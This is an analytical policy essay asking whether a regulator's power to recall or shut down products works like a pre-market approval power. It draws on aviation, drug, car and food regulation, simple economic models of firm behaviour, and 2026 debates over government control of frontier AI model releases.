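# Recall Power as Approval Power: Aviation, Pharmaceuticals and AI Models

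## What recall and approval powers are

Some people argue that a regulator able to force products off the market also controls which products enter it, because no firm will launch a product it expects to have to withdraw.

Governments mostly deal with dangerous products in two ways. Under approval, a firm must get a regulator's permission before selling a product, as with new medicines and new aircraft designs in the United States. Under recall, the firm sells first, then takes back or repairs the product if it proves dangerous. *Recall Power as Approval Power* argues that a strong enough recall power makes firms behave as though they needed permission, even where no law requires it.

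The question has become a practical one in AI. No federal law makes a developer ask before releasing a model. An executive order of June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable systems, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later an export-control order from the Commerce Department led the company Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models for every customer. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that this turned the voluntary scheme into licensing in all but name. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, had drawn the same lesson within days: "you need the government's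 permission to release a frontier AI model". (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.)

Lawmakers are drafting powers to shut AI systems down after release. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". If the argument about recall is right, legislators who vote for a shutdown power are also voting for a licensing system, possibly without meaning to, and without the deadlines and published standards that a licensing law would normally contain. If the argument is wrong, legislators who hope a shutdown power will keep dangerous models from launching will get much less protection than they expect.

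### Approval, recall, withdrawal and grounding

Pre-market approval is a rule that a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and given permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and most food, uses the term this way. Its consumer leaflet *Is It Really FDA Approved?* describes how the agency's experts review a product's safety and effectiveness, and the agency then approves it, before marketing begins.

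The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024), asking whether such a system would suit frontier AI, defines approval more narrowly, as required experiments plus a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Some systems that people casually call approval don't meet this definition. A law that makes firms test their products and publish the findings, but lets them decide whether to launch, is only a testing rule. The definition also excludes permit systems in which officials don't say what evidence would earn permission.

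De facto approval is looser: no law requires permission to launch, but firms wait for the regulator's assent anyway. Conner thinks this now exists for frontier models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the government had still not published its framework, which left it unclear even which models the framework covers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI, but concedes that an established approval process has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, so firms have some idea what to expect.

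Recall, in the broad sense, is the removal or correction of a product already on the market, whether the firm acts alone, at a regulator's request or under an order. A recall can leave every unit where it is, because the FDA's rules in *Title 21* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, count repair, relabelling and even the monitoring of patients as "correction". The FDA reserves "recall" for products that it considers to be in violation of the law and against which it would take legal action, such as seizure, which is narrower than the everyday usage. If a firm rotates old stock or fixes a trivial fault, the FDA calls this a "market withdrawal" rather than a recall.

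A regulator with mandatory recall power can order a firm to recall a product. Without that power it can only ask, and US law counts the resulting recall as voluntary, even if the firm was reluctant. Most recalls are voluntary in this sense, according to *From bans to recalls* (2026), a Brookings policy brief on AI companion bots (chatbots that simulate human companionship).

Withdrawing approval cancels a product's licence and makes further sale unlawful, but it does not by itself retrieve the units people already have. A recall can remove one contaminated batch without affecting the licence. Only products that need approval before sale can have it withdrawn, which excludes cars sold in the United States.

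The distinction between ending sales and retrieving units only partly applies to AI models. Customers usually reach a commercial model over the internet, on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer ends both sale and use when it cuts off access. But nobody can reliably retrieve copies of a model that people have downloaded.

An airworthiness directive is a binding rule that bars anyone from operating an aircraft type unless they deal with a stated unsafe condition, for instance by inspecting or replacing a part. A grounding order is harsher and stops a type from flying until the authority lifts it. "Recall" is not the legal term for either, and the word does not appear in the governing regulation, the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*. But Thrust Flight's *What Is an Airworthiness Directive?*, a flight school's guide, calls a directive "the aviation world equivalent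 of a recall". The comparison is reasonable, except that a directive binds whoever operates the aircraft, while a car recall binds the manufacturer. A directive affects the manufacturer's sales through unhappy customers.

### Timing, proof and refusal

When the regulator acts, who bears the burden of proof, and whether the firm may refuse are three separate questions, but arguments about recall and approval tend to treat them as one. "Approval" suggests that the regulator acts before launch, the firm must prove its case, and the decision is final, while "recall" suggests that the regulator acts after launch and must prove that something is wrong. Actual rules combine timing, burden of proof, and the firm's right to refuse in other ways.

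The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation, observes that US regulators have stepped in on most AI systems after release, often once bad press or a whistleblower has drawn attention to a harm. The institute thinks timing matters a great deal, and says the FDA's power over drug companies is greatest before a drug enters the market and drops sharply afterwards.

The burden of proof determines which side must produce the evidence, and so which side loses when evidence is missing. When little is known about a product, it stays off the market if the firm carries the burden and stays on if the regulator does. AI Now counts it as an advantage of drug approval that the manufacturer has to show a drug is safe, rather than the public having to discover that it isn't. With airworthiness directives, the regulator carries the burden. According to the eCFR, the Federal Aviation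 Administration (FAA) issues a directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, so an aircraft can keep flying when that evidence is missing.

Firms generally carry the burden of proof before launch and regulators carry it afterwards, but Brookings proposes a recall that would put it on firms after launch. Companion bots would come off the market, and their makers would have to prove them safe before putting them back.

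A check before launch can also leave the burden of proof with the government. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to illustrate this unintentionally. Amodei writes that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high standards of safety, which seems to put the burden on the developer. But his list of proposals lets the government block a model only if it determines, in light of outside testing, that the risks are unacceptable. Both rules could be described as "FAA-style regulation", but if the tests are inconclusive, the first keeps the model unreleased and the second allows its release.

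Whether a firm may refuse depends on the legal power behind the demand. A drug company can formally refuse an FDA request for a recall, but the FDA's definition of a recall covers only products against which it would take legal action, so the company is less free to refuse than "voluntary" implies. An airline cannot refuse an airworthiness directive, because every flight in an aircraft that doesn't comply is a violation. Regulators can also make requests before launch. OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, first released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and the Center for American Progress quotes the company's explanation that the government had asked it to.

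The argument about recall is mainly about timing. A firm that foresees a recall order after launch makes its decision before launch, so the regulator's power takes effect before the regulator has said anything. It is less obvious that the burden of proof also shifts, because a firm seeking approval has to prove its own case, while a firm worried about a recall considers what the regulator could prove against it. The argument also requires a recall that the firm cannot refuse, or would lose too much by refusing.

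### Five kinds of product

US law combines approval and recall differently from one product to the next.

| Product | Must a regulator approve it before sale? | Can a regulator order a recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Yes | In effect yes: directives and groundings bar operation |
| New drugs | Yes | For most drugs no: the FDA asks |
| Cars | No: the maker certifies its own vehicles | Yes |
| Conventional food | No, though food additives generally need approval | Yes, for food that the FDA regulates |
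| AI models | No | No dedicated power; the government used export controls in June 2026 |

Approval can be slow. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) puts the FAA's safety reviews of new aircraft at five to nine years, and Amodei says a drug candidate usually takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Cars need no such approval before they are sold in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards administered by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which issues no approval stickers or certificates. Food mostly works in a similar way. The FDA explains that additives go through review, but ingredients with a long history of safe use do not need it.

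There is no approval or recall law for AI models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a statement in which Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over what it considered a narrow flaw, but the order it was objecting to was based on export controls. In late November 2026, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three proposals on emergency powers over AI in California and Congress, none of them yet law.

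Comparing aircraft and drugs is useful for learning how recall works, because the aviation regulator gives orders while the drug regulator mostly makes requests. The comparison cannot show by itself that recall replaces approval, because both products have already been through approval. If an aircraft maker or a drug company takes great care before launch, that care might come entirely from the approval process rather than from fear of a later recall.

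Cars and food provide a clearer test because they have no general approval stage that could explain companies' caution. If a recall power works as an approval power, car makers and food companies would act as though they needed permission, sounding out the regulator before launching products and shelving those it seemed to dislike.

A small example of this appears in NHTSA correspondence from 1971. A builder of tow-truck bodies in Chattanooga had written that there was no record of the agency's approval for the way he mounted certain lamps. The agency answered that it does not "approve" vehicles and that the manufacturer was responsible for conformance, though it was glad to offer informal interpretations on request. One letter proves very little, but a firm seeking approval that no law required is the sort of behaviour we would expect if the argument is right.

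Even this test has problems, because cars have to meet federal standards whether or not anyone checks them before sale, and makers of cars and food can be sued when their products hurt people. A cautious launch may therefore have nothing to do with recall. Still, this comparison is the most relevant to the bills now in draft. A law that only gave the government a power to shut AI models down would put them in the same position as cars and food. Amodei's plan would treat them more like aircraft, with compulsory testing before release and a power to reverse the release afterwards.

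## The case that a power to recall is a power to approve

Suppose a firm has a finished product that it can legally sell without asking anyone, but a regulator can order it off the market later. To launch the product, the firm must spend money it can't get back, such as on advertising and stock, and a recall could turn the launch into a loss. So before spending the money, the firm has to guess what the regulator will do. Economists call this backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then choosing the earlier moves in light of it.

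The regulator will apply some standard when it decides about a recall, perhaps a maximum rate of injuries. A firm that expects to fail that standard has little reason to launch, so it will improve the product or drop it. A firm that can't tell what the standard is will ask the regulator before spending money on the launch, then go ahead if officials sound content and wait if they sound unhappy. The standard for recalling products then becomes the standard for approving them, although no law makes it one and the regulator hasn't issued any orders.

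If a regulator publishes a precise recall standard, a firm can test its own product and launch when it passes, without asking officials first. A firm has a reason to ask only when officials know something about the standard that it doesn't. So a vague recall power should lead firms to ask more often than a clear one, provided that officials stick to what they tell them.

### When it pays to ask

Let B be the firm's profit if the product stays on sale, and L its loss if the regulator recalls it. Let r be the chance of a recall if the firm launches without asking, and s the chance if it gets informal clearance first. Waiting for clearance costs D, mostly in delayed sales. The firm then expects to make:

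- without asking: (1 − r)B − rL, which equals B − r(B + L)
- with clearance: (1 − s)B − sL − D, which equals B − s(B + L) − D

The firm does better by asking for clearance when (r − s)(B + L) > D. A recall costs the firm B + L, because the firm loses the profit B it would have made and also pays L. The difference r − s is how much clearance reduces the risk of a recall.

Some invented figures show how the condition behaves, with B at 100 throughout.

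| Situation | r | s | L | D | Launch without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat | 0.30 | 0.05 | 60 | 20 | 52 | **72** |
| Weak threat | 0.10 | 0.05 | 60 | 20 | **84** | 72 |
| Weak threat, ruinous recall | 0.10 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 50 | **55** |
| Serious threat, unreliable clearance | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60 | 20 | **52** | 48 |
| Serious threat, slow clearance | 0.30 | 0.05 | 60 | 45 | **52** | 47 |

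With L at 60, D at 20 and s at 0.05, the firm switches from launching to asking when the chance of a recall passes 17.5 per cent. A regulator can have this effect without recalling most products, but firms must believe that it would act. They may doubt this if a court might overturn the order or the regulator might be unwilling to cause the disruption. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clear only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly. They work out when a regulator should promise not to look at a case again. A regulator that has made such a promise, or that firms suspect would let a launch stand because of the cost of undoing it, has a low r whatever its statute allows.

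A weak threat can be enough if a recall would be ruinous. At r = 0.10, the firm starts asking once L exceeds 300, three times the profit it hopes to make. The argument therefore fits products with large launch costs better than products a firm can release and withdraw cheaply.

In the fourth row, the threat is as serious as in the first, but the firm doesn't ask for clearance because it is unreliable. Officials who say yes in March may still order a recall in June. The Cato Institute complains of something like this in the government's handling of frontier AI models, writing that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". If officials have a settled view but haven't published it, firms have the most reason to ask. If they don't, clearance offers little protection, and a firm might as well release without asking or stay out of the market.

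The calculation so far shows only whether a firm will ask the regulator. For a no from the regulator to work like a refused licence, the firm must also obey it. Launching anyway still makes money on average as long as r is below B/(B + L), which is 62.5 per cent when L is 60. The regulator's disapproval therefore stops the product only if the firm thinks the probability of a recall after a launch would be higher than that.

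The timing of the firm's spending also matters. Suppose that 50 of the 60 in L is launch spending, and the firm has already paid it before it hears the regulator's answer. The firm can't recover that 50 whatever it does next. It stands to collect 150 if the product survives and to lose only 10 more if it doesn't, so it will defy the regulator unless it puts the chance of a recall above about 94 per cent. A developer that has already paid to train an AI model is in much the same position, and is harder to stop with a threat than one that asks before training begins.

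If recall is certain, the firm will never earn B, so launching pays only if it earns more than L before the order arrives. If L is 60 and the product brings in 10 a month, the firm breaks even after six months. It loses 20 if the regulator acts after four months and makes 30 if the regulator acts after nine. A slow recall power can therefore fail to deter a launch even when everyone knows the product will eventually be recalled.

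Speed matters in the uncertain cases too. If the firm earns E before a recall, the condition for asking becomes (r − s)(B + L − E) > D. In the first row of the table, the firm stops asking once E passes 80.

The argument so far treats the launch as a single event, but most firms expect to deal with the same officials again. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that even a profitable drug company has strong reasons to behave well in front of the FDA, because its future income depends on drugs the agency has yet to authorise. OpenAI may have reasoned similarly when it limited the release of GPT-5.6. According to the law firm Steptoe, the company did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default.

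### A model in which the firm can test

The worked example treats the chance of a recall as fixed, but a real firm can lower it by testing its products and fixing or abandoning the bad ones. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models that decision mathematically. The players are a firm and a regulator that wants whatever is best for society. The product is either good or bad. Neither player knows which, but both see the same evidence, so they share one estimate of the probability that it is good.

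Before launch, the firm pays for tests with public results, and at any moment it can keep testing, give up or launch. After launch, ordinary use provides more evidence at no direct cost. The firm earns a steady income whether the product is good or bad, since customers can't tell the difference. The regulator commits at the start to withdrawing the product permanently if the estimated probability that it is good ever falls to a set threshold.

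Without regulation, this firm would skip testing, launch at once and never withdraw. The withdrawal line changes what a launch is worth. If v is the firm's income per year and i the interest rate, the value of launching is

(v/i) × (1 − ψ)

where ψ (psi) is today's value of one dollar that the firm would receive on the day of withdrawal. The nearer the withdrawal, the closer ψ is to 1. An income of 10 a year at 5 per cent interest is worth 200 if it lasts for ever, but only 40 if ψ is 0.8. A firm that launches with the estimate exactly on the withdrawal line earns nothing, because the product comes straight off again.

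The firm therefore launches only when the estimate is some distance above the line. If its product starts out near the line, it always tests first, however expensive testing is, because even a little good news turns a worthless launch into a profitable one. More good news before launch also delays withdrawal and so lengthens the product's time on the market, which Henry and colleagues call the postponement effect.

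The model gives the recall argument more support than it needs, because the entry standard ends up above the recall standard rather than equal to it. The result does not depend on recalls being expensive, since a withdrawn product in this model only stops earning. The same is true of the worked example. With L at zero, the firm facing a serious threat would still ask, because it expects 75 if it asks and 70 if it does not.

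But the entry standard needn't be the one that an approving regulator would choose. Henry and colleagues compare the withdrawal line with liability, under which the firm pays damages for as long as a bad product is on sale. They set the damages so that the firm would choose to withdraw at the same point. Under the withdrawal line, the firm is slower to give up on testing, because damages don't reduce its expected profits. When testing is cheap, it also launches on weaker evidence than it would under liability. (The paper's introduction has this the other way round, but the formal result and the explanation that follows it support the version given here.) When the damages are just large enough to make the firm withdraw at the ideal moment, a firm facing liability already launches on weaker evidence than would be best for society. Together these results imply that, where testing is cheap, firms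 will launch products too early if the regulator withdraws them at the ideal moment.

The regulator could make firms wait longer before launching by raising the withdrawal line, but then it would also remove products that ought to stay. Henry and colleagues therefore treat approval and withdrawal as complements, because a regulator that controls launches directly can choose the withdrawal line purely for its effect on products already on sale. In this model, a regulator with both powers can't do worse than one with withdrawal alone, since it could always approve products at the point where firms would have launched anyway. So withdrawal fully replaces approval only if the firm and the regulator prefer the same launch point. The model leaves out the cost of running an approval agency, which in practice might justify accepting a somewhat worse launch point.

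How a regulator should combine its powers depends on how much the product benefits people other than the firm. If the firm collects all the benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the damage of a bad one gives the ideal result, and society needs neither approval nor withdrawal orders. If others benefit modestly, the best policy combines approval, withdrawal and some liability. If they benefit greatly, as from a vaccine in a pandemic, Henry and colleagues would drop liability and make both approval and withdrawal lenient, because the firm captures so little of the benefit that it would otherwise give up testing too soon.

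The model makes the recall argument look stronger than it is by assuming that the regulator always keeps its promise to withdraw a product at the threshold, and that the firm knows in advance exactly where the threshold is. The model supports the claim that a recall standard changes what firms launch, but it has no bearing on whether they wait for an official's approval, because nobody in it ever asks for clearance.

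### When a firm would rather not know

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a less accommodating regulator. It can act only after launch, cares more about consumers than about profits, and takes whatever action it prefers at the time, within legal limits. The firm divides a fixed budget between developing the product and investigating its harms, so spending on safety research lowers the chance that it will have a product to sell.

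If the harm is known after launch, the regulator can ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine. If not, the regulator can investigate. If the investigation is inconclusive, it can try to ban the product without proof. The probability that this attempt succeeds reflects the political and judicial obstacles to a ban, and so measures the regulator's credibility. Suppose a regulator would want to remove an unproven product in six cases out of ten. If half its attempts succeed, r in the worked example is 0.30 and the firm asks before launching. If a quarter succeed and everything else is unchanged, r is 0.15 and the firm launches without asking.

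A well-run recall system may not make firms careful. Figueroa and colleagues' main result is that when the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions after launch, the firm has no incentive to investigate harm beforehand. Where the expected harm is modest, the regulator leaves products of unknown harm on sale, so a firm that discovers a harm gets only a fine. Where the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products of unknown harm. A firm could avoid the ban by establishing how harmful its product is, but the efficient fine would then take all the profit.

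Getting firms to investigate early means accepting some bad decisions later. The law could let the regulator ban a product without proof even when the expected harm is small, or it could cap fines when the expected harm is large. Either change would make ignorance worse for the firm relative to knowledge. The recall argument depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A firm may do best by launching without investigating if the regulator needs proof of harm before it can act. But if the regulator can remove a product because evidence is missing, the firm has a reason to gather evidence before launch, which is much closer to what an approval system demands.

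When firms race for a market that only one can win, each investigates less than a monopolist would, because safety research slows them down. In the worked example, such a race raises D, since a firm that waits for clearance may lose the market as well as some sales. Total investigation can still rise because more firms are doing some of it, particularly when luck plays a large part in who wins.

Figueroa and colleagues had in mind products that firms can't easily modify once a harm is discovered, such as asbestos or lead paint. They also mention AI as a technology with this sort of risk, but a developer can often retrain a model or add filters after release. For harms the developer can fix that way, the choice between a ban and a fine is less stark than in their model.

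### Threats that agencies seldom carry out

The economic models assume that the regulator will use the power they give it. Legal scholars have studied agencies that get their way by threatening to act. In *Agency Threats*, Tim Wu (2011) noted that most legal writers regard such threats as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process, but he defended them in some circumstances. Wu argues that threats suit an industry undergoing rapid change, such as after the invention of a new technology, when the facts are unclear and a formal rule might soon be out of date. He thinks informal methods are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

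Wu's defence is in tension with the argument about recall. Firms know least about what the regulator will object to in a new industry, which gives them a reason to ask. But the regulator may not know either, in which case its clearance is unreliable and the firm is in the fourth row of the table. Threats most easily become something like approval when officials have made up their minds but firms don't yet know what they decided. In a fast-moving field, that may not last long.

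Brito (2014) objects to agencies regulating by threat. Brito writes that agencies often use guidance and other informal statements to avoid executive review and similar checks, and that threats they have no power to enforce go even further in avoiding them. An agency with a statutory recall power can enforce its threat by ordering a recall, but the complaint about accountability still applies. A firm that drops a product after an uncomfortable meeting has no decision to appeal, as it would if it had been refused a licence, and outsiders may never learn that the product existed.

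That also makes the effect hard to observe. *Ruling by bullying*, a study of how governments influence internet companies, describes threats of regulation as a form of governance that draws on state power "with the goal of keeping it dormant". If the threat works, the record contains no orders, but the same would be true if the regulator were idle and nobody feared it.

In a Brookings brief on AI companion bots, the law professor Gaia Bernstein writes of recalls that the power "lies in its existence—not in how often it is exercised". Car makers often find defects through their own testing, report them and fix them under the threat of NHTSA enforcement, including criminal sanctions. Medical device makers also recall products themselves or at the FDA's request, and the FDA seldom has to order a recall. Bernstein argues that companies comply because the agency could compel them, and because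 a recall damages their reputation and gives competitors an opening. The threat of a recall should therefore make them test more carefully before launch.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than the evidence for the rest. Voluntary recalls involve products already on sale, so they show that firms cooperate once a defect has turned up, but not that firms held products back for fear of a recall.

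Bernstein's account of competition is more persuasive. A company that makes its companion bot less addictive loses users to rivals that don't, so no company wants to move first. A recall power that covers all of them reduces this disadvantage, because a rival that cuts corners risks having its bot recalled. In the terms of the worked example, a company loses less by waiting when its competitors have to wait as well. This only works if the regulator finds out about harms, so Brookings wants mandatory reporting alongside the recall power.

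Brookings points to "over-the-air" recalls, in which a car maker repairs vehicles by sending them new software, and suggests that developers could modify or disable a bot's harmful features in the same way. Remote recall is quick, so the firm earns less before it takes effect, and the regulator may be more willing to order it. It also costs the firm less, which reduces L. If the developer can send out a fix overnight and carry on selling, the threat of a recall may not be enough to make it seek approval before release. An order to switch the product off until the developer has proved it safe differs because the developer then needs the regulator's agreement to resume sales.

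Brookings still wants pre-market approval as the baseline for new bots. It calls recall the most urgent tool because so many bots are already in use, and approval "can only govern what enters the market next". If a recall power reliably controlled what entered the market next, a regulator with that power would have much less need for a separate approval power.

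## The case that recall falls short of approval

Critics of the argument accept that fear of a recall affects what firms launch, but they deny that it gives the regulator nearly as much control as a licence does.

### When the regulator does nothing

Suppose an agency has the staff to examine 10 products a year, and firms want to launch 100. If the products need approval, 90 wait. If the agency can only recall products, all 100 go on sale, and 90 stay on sale without anyone in government examining them. Anything else that stops the agency from acting, such as a lawsuit, a vacant post or a timid official, also keeps products off the market under approval and leaves them on sale under recall.

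The US government has little capacity to examine AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models when developers volunteer them, has a budget of $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. The paper, which calls for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models, describes this as too little for reliable assessment. A budget this small would delay launches under a licensing law, but under a recall law most models would be released unexamined.

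A defender of the recall argument can answer that firms respond to what an agency might do, and that an agency that says nothing before a launch may still act afterwards. Fear of blame may even make an agency readier to recall than to approve. People blame officials for approving a harmful product, but seldom for delaying a good one. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator whose decisions others judge once the results are known, and finds that she limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter post from 2026, gives the example of the beta blocker propranolol. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it reached Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Once a product is on sale, fear of blame pushes officials towards a recall, because people can see the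 injuries and ask why nobody acted.

This answer holds when the agency is silent by choice. But if firms know that it has no staff to do the work, they will judge a recall unlikely and launch. An agency that acts because injuries have become visible is also acting after people have been hurt.

### Who produces the evidence

Carpenter and Ezell use "approval" to mean required testing combined with a veto. If testing were not required, officials would have to decide based on whatever the firm chose to send them, and if officials had no veto, the firm could launch despite bad results.

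The veto makes firms produce data because the regulator probably sets a higher standard for launch than the firm would. The firm therefore has to keep testing after it has resolved its own doubts, and to test in the way the regulator prefers, since other results may not count. Officials check how the firm ran the tests because they need the results for their own decision. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments, not from the agency's decision.

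The knowledge can be worth having for its own sake. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites project adviser Amy Kapczynski's view that we knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

A recall power alone does not necessarily have this effect, because a firm that tests thoroughly may only give the regulator the proof it needs to order a recall.

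American medicine offers some evidence that recall falls short of approval. The FDA often has firms carry out further studies after it approves a drug, when they can already sell it. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments (31 per cent) after five years. The agency could have withdrawn its approval at any point, but that possibility evidently did not get the remaining studies finished. Some of them may have needed more than five years, so the figure probably overstates the neglect.

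The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them, but gave it no veto over new ones, though vaccines had faced something like a veto since 1902. Review before sale came only in the 1930s, after a series of crises, and firms did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. American drug makers were therefore subject to removal without approval for about three decades. Congress would have had little reason to add a licensing requirement if the removal power had controlled launches equally well, but the problem may have been only that this particular removal power was weak.

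A power to ban without proof gives firms more reason to produce data. Figueroa and colleagues write that this power can "effectively replicate an ex ante approval regime" when the regulator does not investigate for itself and fines leave the firm some profit. The firm then investigates more than is best for society.

In their numerical example, a product is worth 1 to the firm and 1 to consumers. When the expected harm is between 1.22 and 1.49, the firm does not investigate at all under the best policy open to lawmakers, because the losses from the bad bans needed to motivate it would outweigh the benefits. When the expected harm reaches 1.65, letting the regulator ban without proof becomes worthwhile. The firm then spends 38 per cent of its resources on investigating harm, not far from the ideal 43 per cent.

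But if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit to consumers, no version of this power gets the firm to investigate, because the firm knows the regulator would rather leave the product on sale. An approval law can instead require tests of every product, including those officials expect to be fairly harmless.

An approval process for AI may not produce very good evidence. Drug regulators can look for known harms, such as liver damage, and count how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell find no equally well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, expects that companies in a hurry to launch would put pressure on any check before release. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she proposes assessing the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly,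 whether or not they are about to be released. Lawmakers could combine such assessments with a recall power and get at least some of the data without a veto over releases.

### Products that people rely on

A recall is harder for a regulator than refusing a licence, because it takes a product away from people who already use it instead of just disappointing a firm. The FAA's delay in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX and the slow withdrawal of some drugs are the usual examples of regulators hesitating to do this.

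Suppose a product brings benefits of 10, and removing it once people depend on it would also cause 5 in disruption. An official weighing these amounts would refuse to license the product if its expected harm were above 10, but would recall it only if the harm were above 15. A product with an expected harm of 12 would therefore be refused a licence but would not be recalled. A firm can widen this gap by growing fast. If enough hospitals or banks adopt the product before officials take an interest, recalling it may cause more disruption than any official is willing to accept. A recall power can therefore give firms a reason to launch sooner.

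The order that shut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows the disruption that withdrawing a model can cause. According to Just Security, many close allies of the United States were already using one of them, Mythos, to find security weaknesses in critical systems. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Refusing to license the models before their release would probably have caused less alarm, since nobody would yet have relied on them.

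Still, the government did issue the order, so reluctance does not rule out recall even for a very widely used product. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) record in *The Next Mythos Moments* that officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the same month.

Dependence also gives the firm more to lose from a recall, because it has more customers. In the earlier worked example, the expected cost of a recall is its probability multiplied by B + L, the profit forgone plus the loss. If officials' reluctance cuts the probability from 0.30 to 0.10 while success raises B + L from 160 to 480, the expected cost is 48 in both cases. So the threat of a recall may deter a firm just as much even when officials have become less likely to order one. But the public is worse off, because dangerous products that are launched are more likely to stay on the market.

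### Harm that a recall cannot undo

By the time a regulator orders a recall, the product may already have hurt people. Economic models can understate this harm. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that an approval system that puts the whole burden of proof on the firm is inefficient, because it gives up the regulator's own investigation. But they assume, for simplicity, that the product does no harm during that investigation. If it injured people for the year or two the investigation took, approval would look considerably better.

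How much a recall of an AI model can undo depends on how the developer released it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model, which customers use over the internet, can still do after release, including monitoring and limiting use, updating the safeguards, cutting off a customer and discontinuing the model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download them. The developer then loses all those powers over each copy. Whoever holds a copy can retrain it, remove its safety features, build it into another system and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a developer who publishes a fix cannot be sure anyone will install it.

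OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The paper also says people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

A recall order against an open-weight model could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but the existing ones would keep working and spreading. The developer earns little or nothing directly from copies that other people run, so the order would cost it much less than losing a hosted service. The threat of recall is therefore weakest for the models hardest to retrieve, and a regulator who wants control over them has to act before the weights are published. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think officials may then demand so much that few capable open models could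 pass, because attackers can remove whatever safeguards the officials examined.

Staged release partly addresses the problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes options between hosted access and full publication, such as giving the weights only to researchers, and recommends watching what happens at each step. While the model is still hosted, a recall can work normally, and the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. But publishing the weights can't be reversed, so a regulator who wants a say in that decision needs something close to an approval power over that one step.

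Switching off even a hosted model only prevents further use. If a criminal has already used it to find a flaw in a bank's software, the criminal still knows about the flaw. Delaying release gives defenders time to prepare, which a later recall does not. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks may have been enough for companies to fix the software weaknesses that Mythos could find, whereas preparing for biological threats takes far longer because it means developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment.

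Axios reports Toner saying that people could misuse a model inside the company or leak it to an adversary before any release. Neither approval before launch nor a recall power limited to released models would cover these risks, so they are a reason to inspect companies earlier and do little to favor recall over approval.

### Firms with little to lose

A recall deters a firm by threatening it with a loss, so it works less well on firms with little to lose. If the firm in the worked example had assets of only 5 and went bankrupt after losing them, it would launch unless it thought the chance of a recall was above about 95 per cent, rather than 62.5 per cent. A seller who plans to disappear before the recall order arrives has even less to lose.

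Work by Immordino and colleagues, summarised by Figueroa and colleagues, supports this objection in the related case of fines. They find that strict authorisation is best when harm is likely and there is a limit on how much a firm can be made to pay, while leaving firms alone is best for low-risk products. The AI Now Institute is concerned instead with rich technology companies, which it argues treat fines as a routine expense. Recall works better than fines against those companies because it takes away the income from the product.

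An American recall order could not force some developers, such as the Chinese company Z.ai, to withdraw a model. The day after the order against Anthropic, Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and run, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

But an American licensing law could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing it either. Carpenter and Ezell stress that approval also depends on detecting violations and on having an organisation to punish. A small laboratory could train a model without telling anyone, or move to a country with looser rules. The government could instead forbid American firms to use Chinese models, and Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) says some people expect this. Such a ban would regulate users, so it would not require recall or approval power over developers.

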